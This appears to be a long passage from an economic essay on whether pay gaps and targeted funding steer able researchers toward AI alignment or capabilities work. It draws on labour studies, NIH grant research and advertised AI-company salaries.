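Until 2007, nearly all Swedish men took military tests at 18 or 19. The tests covered logic, verbal and spatial ability, and technical understanding, and a psychologist interviewed each man to judge traits such as persistence and emotional stability. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2022) linked the scores to national tax and employment records in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*. Because the army graded each year's recruits on the same curve, the economists could check whether finance hired abler men as its pay rose.

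Average pay in Swedish finance rose from about 110% of pay in the rest of the private sector in the mid-1980s to 170% in 2014, almost exactly as in the United States. Yet finance workers' ability did not improve relative to other workers' between 1990 and 2017. Men with the highest cognitive score made up about 5% of the men in finance and 4% of men elsewhere, and the ratio hardly changed. Böhm and colleagues found the same result when they looked at recent entrants and when they added back Swedes who had left to work abroad.

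They attribute up to half of the rise in relative pay to finance firms sharing their growing profits with staff. Even secretaries and doorkeepers in finance saw their pay rise relative to other workers' pay, which suggests that banks were not bidding only for rare talent.

The Swedish figures have a major limitation as a guide to an enhanced cohort, because the highest score covers the top 4% of men and only about 1 in 400 of those men would be in the top 1 in 10,000. Finance could have recruited many more profoundly gifted people without visibly changing the figures.

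#### Why the two results differ

The French study measures how much more finance pays an able engineer than a less able one, while the Swedish study measures whether finance's workforce became more able as its pay rose. Both findings could be correct, because a bank could pay its best analyst far more and still employ the same mix of people as before. The economists disagree about why pay rose. Célérier and Vallée attribute the rise to growing rewards for talent, while Böhm and colleagues find that these explain little of it. Part of the disagreement may come from the samples, since the French study covers only engineers and the Swedish study covers everyone from fund managers to clerks.

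It is still puzzling that higher pay did not bring in abler Swedes. Finance employed about the same share of workers throughout, so better pay should have produced more applicants per job and let employers choose the best of them. Böhm and colleagues found that most people who work in finance enter it by 30, and that family ties and local connections may help them get a job. Some able people may have wanted the money but failed to get in, and records of who works in an industry can't identify them.

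One group in the Swedish data did move. Among engineering graduates with the highest cognitive score, the share entering finance rose from around 1% in 1990 to 3% in 2014, while the share entering information technology (IT) rose from under 10% to about 20% and manufacturing's share fell from 30% to about 15%. Finance paid substantially more than IT, and the gap had grown, but far more of these engineers moved to IT. IT had many more new jobs for them and, presumably, problems closer to those they had trained for.

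Marin and Vona (2022), in *Finance and the Reallocation of Scientific, Engineering and Mathematical Talent*, also found technical graduates moving into finance and earning large pay premiums there. The movement was strongest among experienced workers, so studies of first jobs may miss some of it. But Marin and Vona counted people by degree, so their results don't show whether finance drew abler people or only replaced economists, for example, with equally able physicists.

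### MIT graduates and Putnam winners

MIT students are closer to what an enhanced cohort might be like. Shu studied those who graduated between 1994 and 2012. Among science and engineering majors from the classes of 2006 to 2008, just before the financial crisis reduced hiring, about 9% went straight into finance and 46% into graduate study in science or engineering. Among mathematics majors, 24.5% chose finance.

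The students with the best grades were the least likely to enter finance. An increase of one standard deviation in grades was associated with a 44% lower chance of doing so. This pattern held for trading and quantitative analysis as well as investment banking. Students with better grades also later produced more patents, so grades measured something useful for research.

But the students with the best grades avoided jobs in technical industries about as much as jobs in finance, because so many of them went to graduate school instead. Grades also reflect interest and effort as well as ability. Among the mathematics and engineering majors, those who later entered finance had arrived at MIT with admission scores only 0.17 standard deviations below those of students who went into science and engineering, but by their final year their grades were 0.63 standard deviations lower. They were also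 more likely to join fraternities, sororities and sports teams. They were probably almost as able as the others, but less absorbed in their subjects.

The 2008 crisis suddenly reduced the number of finance jobs, which gave Shu something close to an experiment. Students who were in their first year then became more likely to major in science or engineering and less likely to choose management or economics. Only 3% to 4% of the class seem to have changed their plans, and those who did had below-average academic records for MIT. If the same is true of an enhanced cohort, changes in pay would mostly sway people who were already undecided, and would sway few of the exceptional researchers.

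Shu also traced 462 people from 82 universities who had done well in the Putnam Competition, a very difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. The winners were less likely than the other high scorers to work in finance and more likely to work in universities or research jobs. Agarwal and Gaule found the same leaning towards universities among the highest-scoring olympiad medallists. These are the most relevant results on exceptional people, though everyone in both samples had chosen to spend their youth on mathematics.

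Finance also attracts students for reasons other than money. In interviews published by the Scholars Strategy Network, students at elite universities described recruitment by Wall Street and consulting firms as a measure of how clever they were. One with little work experience had concluded that "these are the things that people from Harvard go do". An alignment group that recruited on the same campuses might win over some of these students without matching the salaries.

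### How strongly people respond to lifetime pay

Someone choosing a first job may care less about the starting salary than about what the career will pay over decades. In *Careers in Finance*, Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio (2026) followed 11,255 American professionals through their online career profiles and estimated each person's pay from job title, industry and year. For each industry, they calculated the steady salary that a cautious worker would value as highly as a typical career there, given its raises and risks. That salary was about $113,000 a year in asset management and investment banking, $87,800 in high tech and $72,250 in services.

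They compared these figures with the choices of people who started work between 1989 and 2007. When high tech's advantage over services increased by one standard deviation, the chance of starting in high tech rose by 1.8 percentage points, from about 9.5% to 11.3%. When the advantage of asset management and investment banking increased by one standard deviation, that chance fell by 1 percentage point. This drop was clear only among people with a master's degree or doctorate, who are also the most likely to become AI researchers. Differences in starting salary had no detectable effect.

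Pay therefore had some influence, but most people would have started in the same industry anyway. Those choices tended to last. Twenty years later, about three-quarters of people were still in finance if they had started there, or still outside it if they had not. An AI company that attracted an enhanced graduate at 22 with the prospect of a lucrative career could benefit for decades.

The estimates are less informative about the ablest people, because Ellul and colleagues gave the same estimated salary to everyone with the same job title, industry and year. This means they can't distinguish a brilliant trader from an ordinary one. They also assumed that people starting work could roughly foresee how pay in each industry would develop. If those people often guessed wrong, the study probably understates how much they cared about money.

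### What scientists give up for work they like

A *compensating differential* is the pay a worker gives up for a job they like better, or the extra pay they need to accept one they like less. It is hard to measure because the best workers often get both higher pay and better working conditions. A star biologist may have a higher salary and more freedom than a mediocre one, so comparing them would suggest that biologists give up no pay for freedom.

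Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and looking for permanent work, and collected 166 offers from the 66 who had more than one. Jobs that allowed biologists to publish paid about the same as jobs that did not when Stern compared offers across people, but about 25% less when Stern compared offers to the same person. Jobs that let biologists continue their earlier research also tended to pay less.

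The average offer was a little over $60,000. Suppose a biologist can earn $80,000 at a company that keeps its research secret, or $60,000 at one that lets her publish, and the jobs are otherwise identical. The compensating differential is $20,000 a year, or 25% of the higher salary. If she takes the lower offer, publishing must be worth at least $20,000 a year to her. A colleague who values it at only $10,000 a year would take the higher offer.

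The difference in pay can understate how much a scientist values publishing, because the employer may benefit from it too. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, gives a simple version of Stern's model. If a scientist would earn *γ* in a job without publishing, a job with it pays

*γ*(1 + *φβ* − *α*).

Here *α* is the value she places on publishing and *β* is the extra revenue it brings her employer, both as fractions of *γ*, and *φ* is her share of that revenue. Suppose her salary without publishing, *γ*, is $80,000, and publishing is worth 40% of that to her. It also brings in revenue worth 30% of *γ*, perhaps because she hears about other scientists' discoveries sooner, and she gets half of that. Her pay is then $80,000 × (1 + 0.15 − 0.40), or $60,000. She gives up $20,000 a year in pay to publish, which she values at $32,000.

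The 25% figure is imprecise. More than nine-tenths of the offers allowed publication, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that did not. The difference was smaller and less certain when Stern left out university jobs. Myers points out that the method also assumes employers agreed on how good each scientist was. Stern's biologists had already spent years in poorly paid research training, which suggests they cared more about science than most equally able people do.

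Scientists also differ in how much they care about pay. In a survey of science and engineering PhD students published in 2010, Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann found that those who preferred jobs in industry cared more about salary, and less about publishing and independence, than those who preferred universities. A pay gap that one student would ignore could easily lead another to choose industry.

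Alignment jobs can attract researchers at lower pay than capabilities jobs only if they offer something that capabilities jobs lack. Freedom to publish may not be such an advantage, since it depends more on the employer than on the subject. The purpose of the work differs more clearly, but Stern did not measure how much pay people would give up for that.

### How much a pay gap predicts

The earlier example of two jobs shows why the same preference for alignment might be enough to make some people choose it but not others. Suppose the alignment job pays everyone $150,000 and the capabilities job pays in proportion to productivity.

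| Productivity compared with average | Pay in alignment | Pay in capabilities | Pay cut for choosing alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150,000 | $100,000 | None |
| 1.5 | $150,000 | $150,000 | None |
| 2 | $150,000 | $200,000 | 25% |
| 3 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 50% |
| 5 | $150,000 | $500,000 | 70% |

If everyone would accept 25% less pay to work on alignment, the field would keep people up to twice as productive as the average. Someone five times as productive as the average would have to care about alignment far more than the biologists Stern studied seem to have cared about publishing. Alignment groups could reduce this problem by paying exceptional people much more, if they had the money and could identify them.

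Yet the best MIT students and the Putnam winners leaned towards research, although finance would probably have paid them very well. One possible reason is that the ablest people get more out of research, because they solve better problems and win more recognition. Another is that people who love a subject work harder at it and score higher, so high scores partly reflect that love. An enhanced cohort would have the ability but not necessarily the love, and might be more easily drawn away by high pay than Putnam winners are.

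The effect of higher pay on the race between the fields also depends on which careers it draws people from. In the illustrative cohort of 1,000, 200 people enter capabilities and 20 enter alignment, and alignment needs four to break even. Suppose better pay increased recruitment to capabilities by 19%, the proportional change Ellul and colleagues found for high tech. Capabilities would gain 38 people, and alignment would then need about five to break even. If all 38 would otherwise have become doctors or traders, alignment would keep its 20 recruits and still be comfortably ahead. If 16 of them would otherwise have worked on alignment, it would have only four recruits and fall just short.

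That second case is a real possibility, because alignment and capabilities research are much more alike than science and finance. A mathematician who would hate trading may be happy in either kind of AI research, and so need less money to switch between them. The studies of finance suggest that a pay gap alone doesn't reliably predict whether an exceptional person will leave research, but they probably understate how much the gap could affect which kind of AI research that person does.

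## Whether researchers change subject to follow funding

Besides raising salaries, funders can attract researchers to a subject by paying for research on it, which people who want more alignment research often propose. Established scientists may then switch to the funded subject, newcomers may choose it as their first field, or the people already working there may simply earn more. An extra $10 million a year could hire 50 new alignment researchers at $200,000 each, or give 50 existing ones a $200,000 rise without adding any researchers.

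### The price of a small change of topic

The best evidence on established scientists comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which estimates how much money it takes to change what they work on. It uses data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists can send the NIH almost any proposal, but the agency also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a narrow topic. A typical request offers $2 million to $3 million for work on a topic such as opioid abuse therapy or children's brain tumours, according to Myers's *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*.

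Any biomedical scientist can answer or ignore a request. If it concerns children's brain tumours, someone who already studies them can apply with little extra effort, while a lung cancer specialist would have to learn much more. If the lung specialist applies only when the sum on offer is larger, the extra money shows how much is needed to offset the change of topic. Myers compared about 140,000 potential applicants with every request, which produced more than 20 million pairs. The average chance that a given scientist applied to a given request was about 1 in 1,800.

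To measure how far each scientist would have to move, Myers used the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, a database of medical papers. It compares two documents, *a* and *b*, by the topics they share:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *wⱼ,ₐ* × *wⱼ,ᵦ*, where *wⱼ,ₓ* = *λⱼ,ₓ* × √(1/*fⱼ*).

Here *fⱼ* is how common topic *j* is across all documents, and *λⱼ,ₓ* rises with how often the topic occurs in document *x*. When a topic occurs equally often in two documents, its contribution to their similarity is proportional to 1/*fⱼ*. A shared topic found in 1 document in 10,000 counts 100 times as much as one found in 1 in 100, so two papers about the Zika virus are rated much more similar than two papers that merely both used mice.

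The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives an example of how small the changes are. After a virologist tests a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine, and an average one would be a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, both also in rhesus monkeys. Those two projects differ by one standard deviation of similarity, but an outsider would probably say that the virologist had not changed subject.

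Larger sums attract more rivals, so a simple comparison would make scientists look less interested in money than they are. To correct for this, Myers predicted each person's chance of applying, added up the predictions to estimate how many rivals each scientist expected, and re-estimated the effect of money with that number held constant. In one version of the model, this raised the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in funding from 2.4 to 4.1 extra applications per 10,000 opportunities. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity added 17.5. The American Council on Science and Health reports from the 2018 draft that applicants treated one more competitor as equivalent to losing about $80,000.

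Most scientists who answer a funding request were already doing work very close to its topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The abstract of the 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, estimates that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract refers only to "a substantial amount of funding", but the appendix keeps the fourfold estimate. In the blog summary, Myers says a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change of direction.

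These figures are consistent. If quadrupling the usual grant takes an extra $1 million a year, the extra is three times the usual grant, so the usual grant is about $333,000 a year. Over a four-year grant, the extra totals $4 million. In a 2024 lecture, Myers put the *elasticity of science*, the percentage change in similarity for each 1% change in expected funding, at about 0.1. Quadrupling the funding increases it by 300%, which at that elasticity changes similarity by about 30%.

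The $4 million is funding for a laboratory, not personal income. It may also overstate the cost of getting a scientist to change subject. NIH staff told Myers that they often use requests to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, where few scientists had chosen to work, so part of the money may compensate people for a topic they find dull. Alignment funders might pay less if researchers find the subject interesting, or more if researchers think it is too vague to make progress on.

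A second comparison supports the view that changing topic is difficult. The same scientist's first-year award was about 22% larger under a request than under an ordinary application, or 12% larger over the life of the grant. If changing topic were easy, scientists would have moved to the competitions with larger awards until the difference disappeared, but too few were willing to move.

It is less clear whether scientists stay in the new topic. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for. According to the blog summary, both effects fade after four to five years, but in the 2024 lecture the answer to whether the changes persist is "yes". The two sources may describe the same results, judged against the length of a grant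 in one and a career in the other, since the appendix follows publications for only five years after the decision.

### Why established researchers stay put

Researchers who change subject may need new equipment, because a machine bought for one kind of experiment may be useless for another. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. Those who switch also lose the advantage of knowing what others have tried, which methods fail and whom to ask for help.

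That loss is visible in researchers' published work. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2022) compares the journals cited in each of 37 million papers with those its author had cited over the previous three years. Scores run from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for an entirely new one. A paper scores 0.5 if its author has always cited two journals equally and now replaces one of them with a third.

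About 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers furthest from it. Patents showed a similar decline, from 8.0% to 3.8%. Researchers whose work is going badly may be more likely to change subject, which would exaggerate the penalty for changing. But Hill and colleagues still found a penalty, about 28% less steep, when they compared papers by the same person in the same year and journal. The penalty has grown over five decades, probably because researchers have become more specialised.

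Scientists moved in large numbers anyway during the pandemic. By May 2020, COVID-19 was the subject of 4.5% of all new scientific papers. Those papers were unusually far from their authors' previous work, with a median score of 0.82 against 0.60 for other papers that year. Journals were eager for research on the virus, but the pivot penalty offset much of that advantage. The 45% of COVID papers furthest from their authors' earlier work appeared, on average, in less influential journals than papers on other topics by researchers who had stayed close to their subject.

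Money, prestige, lockdowns and a wish to help all pushed people in the same direction, so the episode can't show which mattered most. It does suggest that established AI researchers could turn to alignment quickly if the danger became obvious to everyone. But many would be less productive for a while, and if the warning came late, they might have too little time to learn.

Older scientists were more likely than younger ones to move into COVID research, perhaps because they had staff and secure jobs, while younger colleagues had to finish the project that would earn them a post. The analysis covers only people with at least five papers over their careers, so it provides little evidence about students who have yet to choose a subject.

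*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that scientists whose collaborators had varied expertise changed their research interests more, while those with large networks changed less. Most moved to subjects near what they already knew, because distant ones were harder to learn. A capabilities researcher who regularly works with alignment researchers would presumably find it easier to move into alignment than one who knows nobody in the field.

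### When funding disappears

Scientists also respond to losing funding. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) studied American scientists who had collaborated with Chinese colleagues before relations between the two countries worsened. Afterwards, they had more trouble getting funding and were more likely to change topics than comparable scientists without such collaborations. Those who kept their topics lost more funding than this comparison group, while those who switched did about as well in federal funding. Scientists in the most politically risky areas lost more funding and were also more likely to switch topics.

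The scientists chose whether to switch, so the more adaptable ones may have been better at winning grants anyway. Still, the results suggest that people who would refuse a bonus to change subject may do it to keep a laboratory open. If governments cut off money for capabilities research, as they might under the shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares want, some capabilities researchers would probably look for a closely related subject that still had funding, such as alignment.

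Short gaps in funding can also disrupt a laboratory. *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) studied delays in renewing the R01, the NIH grant that biomedical scientists generally need to set up an independent laboratory. Over the two years around a delayed renewal, laboratories with only one R01 spent on average 26% less than uninterrupted ones, and 94% less in the worst month. Most of the reduction was in payments to staff. Universities may have kept some of these people on with other money, for instance by paying graduate students to teach. Laboratories with several grants kept their spending stable.

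If alignment groups depend on one donor and AI companies have many sources of income, a job at an alignment group is less secure than a job at an AI company that pays the same. A student choosing a field has reason to consider that difference.

### How much of the money becomes higher pay

The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that extra research funding may raise researchers' pay instead of producing more research. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so a sudden increase in funding makes employers compete for existing scientists. Goolsbee found that federal research spending in the United States raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Economists who ignored these pay rises may have overestimated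 the effectiveness of the spending by 30% to 50%.

Suppose an alignment funder pays 50 researchers $200,000 each and doubles its budget from $10 million to $20 million. At the old salary it could employ 100 people. If competition raises the salary to $250,000, it can employ only 80, and $2.5 million of the new money goes to raises for the original 50.

New funding also raises salaries at employers that received none of it. Goolsbee pointed out that government spending raises the salaries private companies must pay for scientists. In AI, the pressure on salaries would mostly come from companies. When they spend more on capabilities research, alignment groups that hire the same kinds of people have to pay more too, so a fixed alignment budget employs fewer people.

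Higher pay may be worthwhile if it keeps an exceptional researcher from leaving, since losing that person could harm the field more than losing several others. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimates from a national survey of American researchers that productivity is very unequal, and that allocating the current research budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars.

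Over a longer period, higher funding can also attract new people, but funding may have tightened by the time they finish training. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen studied an example in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). The NIH budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then failed to keep up with inflation. Laboratories had expanded during the boom and trained more young scientists, many of whom were looking for their first grants just as grants became scarce. Freeman and Van Reenen argued that steadier growth would have served these young scientists better.

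A student who started a six-year doctorate in 2001 because biology was booming would have finished in 2007, well into the slowdown. Someone who chose alignment during a sudden increase in donations could also finish after funding had slowed. An enhanced cohort might notice this risk sooner than most students and prefer a field whose funding looked likely to last.

Funders may also get less change than they expect. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared European Union and NIH health programmes with the papers they produced. The programmes changed the kinds of projects funded more than they changed the published research. Some applicants may describe their existing plans in the funder's preferred terms. Alignment funders would have to watch for this because so much work on making models reliable also makes them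 better products.

Targeted funding can still work. *Three Essays On The Costs Of Inducing Innovation* (2018), a doctoral dissertation, found that the NIH could increase output in the areas of science it chose. A funder doesn't need to persuade the average scientist to change subject if enough people already work close to the one it wants to support. In alignment, there may be only a few hundred such people, so a funder with a large budget could run out of them quickly.

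### Choosing a first field

Most members of an enhanced cohort would encounter these incentives before they had specialised. Myers's estimate covers people who already have published work and a reputation among colleagues. A 20-year-old mathematician has neither, and would need several years of study whether they chose alignment, capabilities research or cryptography. Funding could therefore influence that choice far more than an elasticity of 0.1 suggests. The Swedish engineers' move into information technology as its jobs multiplied is consistent with this, but nobody has measured an equivalent elasticity for profoundly gifted students.

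The number of established researchers still limits how fast newcomers can enter a field, because newcomers need someone to train them. If a field has 100 senior people who can each supervise two beginners, it can take 200 at a time. More money would not increase that number much until some of the beginners became supervisors or experienced people moved in from elsewhere.

If enhanced people followed the available jobs, their effect on the balance between alignment and capabilities would depend on how fast each field was growing. In the illustrative example, alignment has 1,000 researchers and capabilities 50,000. If both fields hired the equivalent of 10% of their workforce in the year the cohort graduates, there would be 100 jobs in alignment and 5,000 in capabilities. A cohort that divided itself in proportion to the openings would then split 1 to 50, which is the break-even ratio. If alignment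 hired 20% instead, the split would be 1 to 25, and alignment would gain. Funders could therefore improve the balance without matching what companies spend on capabilities, as long as alignment had more openings for its size than capabilities did.

Some of those recruits would take jobs that ordinary researchers would otherwise hold. An enhanced person who does the work of five then adds the equivalent of four. If this were true of every recruit, the 20 alignment recruits in the earlier example would increase their field's output by 8% instead of 10%, and the 200 capabilities recruits would increase theirs by 1.6% instead of 2%. The break-even ratio would stay the same.

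People may also choose a subject for the money they expect it to attract later. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Myers describes in the 2024 lecture, scientists divide their effort between a technology that customers already want and one that customers may want in future. Suppose there is a 20% chance that demand will shift to the second technology, and a 50% chance that a rival will overtake any improvement a scientist makes today. A successful improvement raises quality from 1 to 1.5. Improving the popular technology earns the scientist 1.5 now and an expected 0.6 later, or 2.1 in total. Improving the unpopular one earns an expected 0.15, one-fourteenth as much.

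When a rival overtakes a scientist, society loses less than the scientist does, because the rival builds on the scientist's improvement. Counting those later benefits, the popular technology is worth 3.0 to society and the unpopular one 0.375, a ratio of only 8 to 1. Scientists who follow rewards therefore put too little effort into subjects that may become important later. If companies and governments will pay properly for alignment only after a serious accident, too few people will work on it beforehand, according to the model.

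The difficulty of changing subject keeps some scientists in unfashionable fields, where they may prove useful when demand changes. It could also make an enhanced cohort's first choices last for decades. If its members graduated while capabilities research was expanding and alignment was not, funders who later put more money into alignment would have to persuade them to leave established specialities, whereas a few years earlier the funders might have needed only to pay for their training.

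How strongly this applies depends on how far apart the subjects are. A biologist who has spent ten years on protein folding would have a lot to learn before doing useful alignment work. A capabilities researcher who trains language models already has most of the skills needed to test them for deception, and might switch in a few months. Enhanced people who chose medicine would probably not move into either kind of AI research, but those who chose capabilities or alignment might still switch to the other.

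### Biomedical grants and corporate AI

Myers warned that the results apply to science similar to biomedicine and to requests on the scale the NIH was using. AI differs in ways that mostly make it easier to change subject. The chips that train a model can also run safety tests on it, so a team that switches can keep its equipment. Methods also go out of date quickly, so experienced researchers have less specialised knowledge to lose.

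An NIH scientist who wins $4 million gets a larger laboratory, while an AI researcher who takes a job at a company may get a much larger income. People who wouldn't change topics for a larger laboratory might do so for a house or an early retirement. NIH requests also offered a few million dollars at a time, so estimates based on them can't show how scientists would react to an industry that spends billions.

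The greatest difference between grant-funded and company research is who chooses the topic. An NIH-funded scientist can ignore a request for applications and submit a proposal on something else. A company's managers can move a whole team from safety tests to a new product, and a researcher who objects may have to resign. For many enhanced people, choosing between alignment and capabilities could start with choosing an employer, which might later change their work.

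## Pay and hiring at AI companies, trading firms and alignment groups

California and New York require most employers to state a salary range in job advertisements, so anyone can compare the salaries an AI company offers for alignment and capabilities work. The ranges leave out shares and usually bonuses, and shares can be worth more than the salary if the company grows quickly.

### What the jobs are and what they pay

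OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* is a job designing experiments on how reliably models follow human intent and finding better ways for people to supervise them. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* is for someone who can design more intelligent models and make them run efficiently, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026) covers the later training of AI agents. The division between alignment and capabilities work is less clear in OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, a job involving reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The description mentions both, although the team is called "RL Capabilities".

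Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists projects such as training a model to subvert the company's own safety techniques, to see whether it succeeds. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* is a job developing large language models, while its *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) covers the later stages, which aim to improve capabilities, alignment and safety together. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) includes building controls to limit the damage if the company's own agents were misaligned. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) is a more senior safety post.

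The university figures in the table come from the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*, a survey of North American computing departments. For trading firms, Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026) and eFinancialCareers' *Morning Coffee* give average total pay instead of a salary range.

| Employer | Post | Kind of work | Salary | Other pay |
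|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment | Alignment | $295,000–$500,000 | Shares, possible bonus |
| OpenAI | Misalignment research | Alignment | $295,000–$445,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI | Alignment science | Alignment | $250,000–$445,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI | Training | Capabilities | $300,000–$600,000 | Shares, possible bonus |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and reasoning | Mostly capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 | Shares, possible bonus |
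| OpenAI | Agent post-training | Capabilities | $295,000–$445,000 | Shares, possible bonus |
| Anthropic | Alignment science | Alignment | $350,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic | Post-training | Both | $350,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic | Pretraining | Capabilities | $350,000–$850,000 | Shares |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and alignment engineer | Alignment | $174,000–$253,000 | 15% target bonus, shares |
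| Google DeepMind | Research scientist | General AI research | $174,000–$252,000 | Bonus, shares |
| Google DeepMind | Senior staff, safety | Alignment | $262,000–$365,000 | Shares |
| Universities | Full professor | Any computing research | $203,943 for nine months | Possible summer pay |
| Universities | Assistant professor | Any computing research | $131,032 for nine months | Possible summer pay |
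| Universities | Postdoc | Any computing research | $66,504 | None |
| Jane Street | All staff | Trading | Average total pay of $2.68 million | Included |
| Citadel Securities | All staff | Trading | Average total pay of about $2 million | Included |

### Alignment and capabilities at the same company

Salaries for alignment work and other AI research start at almost the same level. OpenAI's main alignment role starts $5,000 below its training role, a difference of less than 2%, and its misalignment, agent and reasoning roles have identical ranges. The one clear exception to these similar starting salaries is OpenAI's alignment science role, which starts at $250,000. Anthropic advertised alignment science and post-training roles on the same day in March 2026 at the same salary. At Google DeepMind, the ranges for an alignment engineer and a research scientist differ by only $1,000 at the top.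 Seniority makes a much larger difference there, as the senior safety role starts above the top of both ranges. Google DeepMind's *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind* listing offers $147,000 to $211,000.

The pay gap is larger at the top of the salary range. OpenAI will pay up to $600,000 for training and $500,000 for alignment, so someone who could get either maximum would give up 17% by choosing alignment. Anthropic's maximum is $850,000 for pretraining and $500,000 for alignment science, which is a 41% cut. The biologists Stern studied gave up about 25% to be able to publish.

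Murphy and colleagues' theory suggests that the most able people focus most on these maximum salaries, and an enhanced researcher could probably earn close to them. An exceptional recruit could therefore give up several hundred thousand dollars a year by choosing alignment, even if it pays typical recruits as well as capabilities work does.

But a wide range may only mean that a company will consider both junior and senior people for the same post. Anthropic's ranges also vary a lot between advertisements. In January 2026, it offered $340,000 to $425,000 for a post preparing training data and scaling up training runs, which is less than it offered for alignment science two months later. Another post advertised at about the same time started at $500,000 and favoured people who had built the simulated tasks used to train models. A third, for which a background in alignment was an advantage,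 paid $315,000 to $340,000. A shortage of particular skills may explain more of this variation than the difference between alignment and capabilities.

The advertisements don't list how many shares each person gets, so total pay could differ even when salaries are equal. Suppose an alignment researcher and a capabilities researcher each have a salary of $400,000, but the alignment researcher also receives $200,000 a year in shares and the capabilities researcher receives $400,000 in shares. The alignment researcher earns 25% less in total. If the shares triple in value, the totals become $1 million and $1.6 million, and the alignment researcher earns 37.5% less.

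Shares also give alignment researchers a financial interest in the company's growth. A researcher who concludes that a new model is too dangerous to release could lose money if the company agrees and withholds it.

### Pay at universities, governments and non-profits

The typical computing department paid its assistant professors an average of $131,032 for nine months' work in 2025. Professors can often earn more in the summer from research grants or other work. An assistant professor who earned at the same rate all year would make about $175,000, roughly the bottom of Google DeepMind's pay range for alignment jobs. A full professor would make about $272,000, less than OpenAI's starting salary for most alignment posts. The Computing Research Association found that private universities paid more than public ones, but even their full professors had a median of about $230,000 for nine months.

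A new graduate who chose OpenAI's alignment team over its training team would earn $5,000 a year less. One who became an assistant professor instead of joining OpenAI would earn about $164,000 a year less, not counting any summer pay, and a postdoc would earn less than a quarter of the OpenAI salary.

Governments also pay much less than AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, advertised technical posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, or roughly $85,000 to $190,000. The main US federal pay scale stops at about $197,000 in 2026. Government AI institutes can offer early access to models and some influence over policy, which may matter more than money to people who want governments to restrain AI companies.

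Non-profit alignment groups can match a company's salary if their donors give enough, but they have no shares to offer. If a company pays $350,000 in salary and $350,000 in shares, a researcher who moves to a non-profit on the same salary takes a 50% pay cut. A researcher who moves from capabilities to alignment within the company might not lose any pay.

The largest pay gap for most researchers is therefore between AI companies and other employers. High pay could draw enhanced graduates to Anthropic or OpenAI, but they could still work on alignment there, so the number of people in the field need not fall. But it would concentrate alignment researchers at the companies whose models they are supposed to check, where managers can change what they work on.

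### Trading firms

Trading firms pay far more on average than the salaries AI companies advertise. Bloomberg reported that Jane Street paid its staff $9.38 billion in 2025, more than twice what it paid in 2024. That averages $2.68 million per employee, more than five times the top advertised salary for alignment work at OpenAI or Anthropic, although the advertised salaries exclude shares.

An average is a poor guide to what a new recruit would earn. If 350 senior people at a firm of 3,500 received $15 million each, the other 3,150 would average about $1.3 million. That would still be an extraordinary income for a 25-year-old, but only half the headline figure. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) also attributed part of the firm's 2025 profits to the rising value of its stakes in privately held companies, rather than to trading.

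These firms would have trouble employing a large enhanced cohort at that level of pay. Jane Street has about 3,500 employees, so hiring 1,000 enhanced people would increase its staff by 29%. Traders also compete for many of the same opportunities, so if several firms hired hundreds of people who could all spot the same mispriced bond, each firm would make less from it.

Traders could still support alignment by donating. Someone who earned $2 million and donated $600,000 could pay for two alignment researchers at $300,000 each. This would help more than doing alignment research themselves if the field mainly lacked money, but less if it mainly lacked exceptional people and the trader was one of them.

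### The $250 million offer and typical pay

The largest AI packages are much bigger than anything in the table. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. The researcher had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers.

Such an offer can make commercial sense because one person's idea may affect a huge investment. If a company spends $100 billion on computing power and a researcher makes it 0.1% more efficient, that saves $100 million. An alignment researcher who prevents a disaster may do far more good, but most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, and nobody can measure how much harm was avoided.

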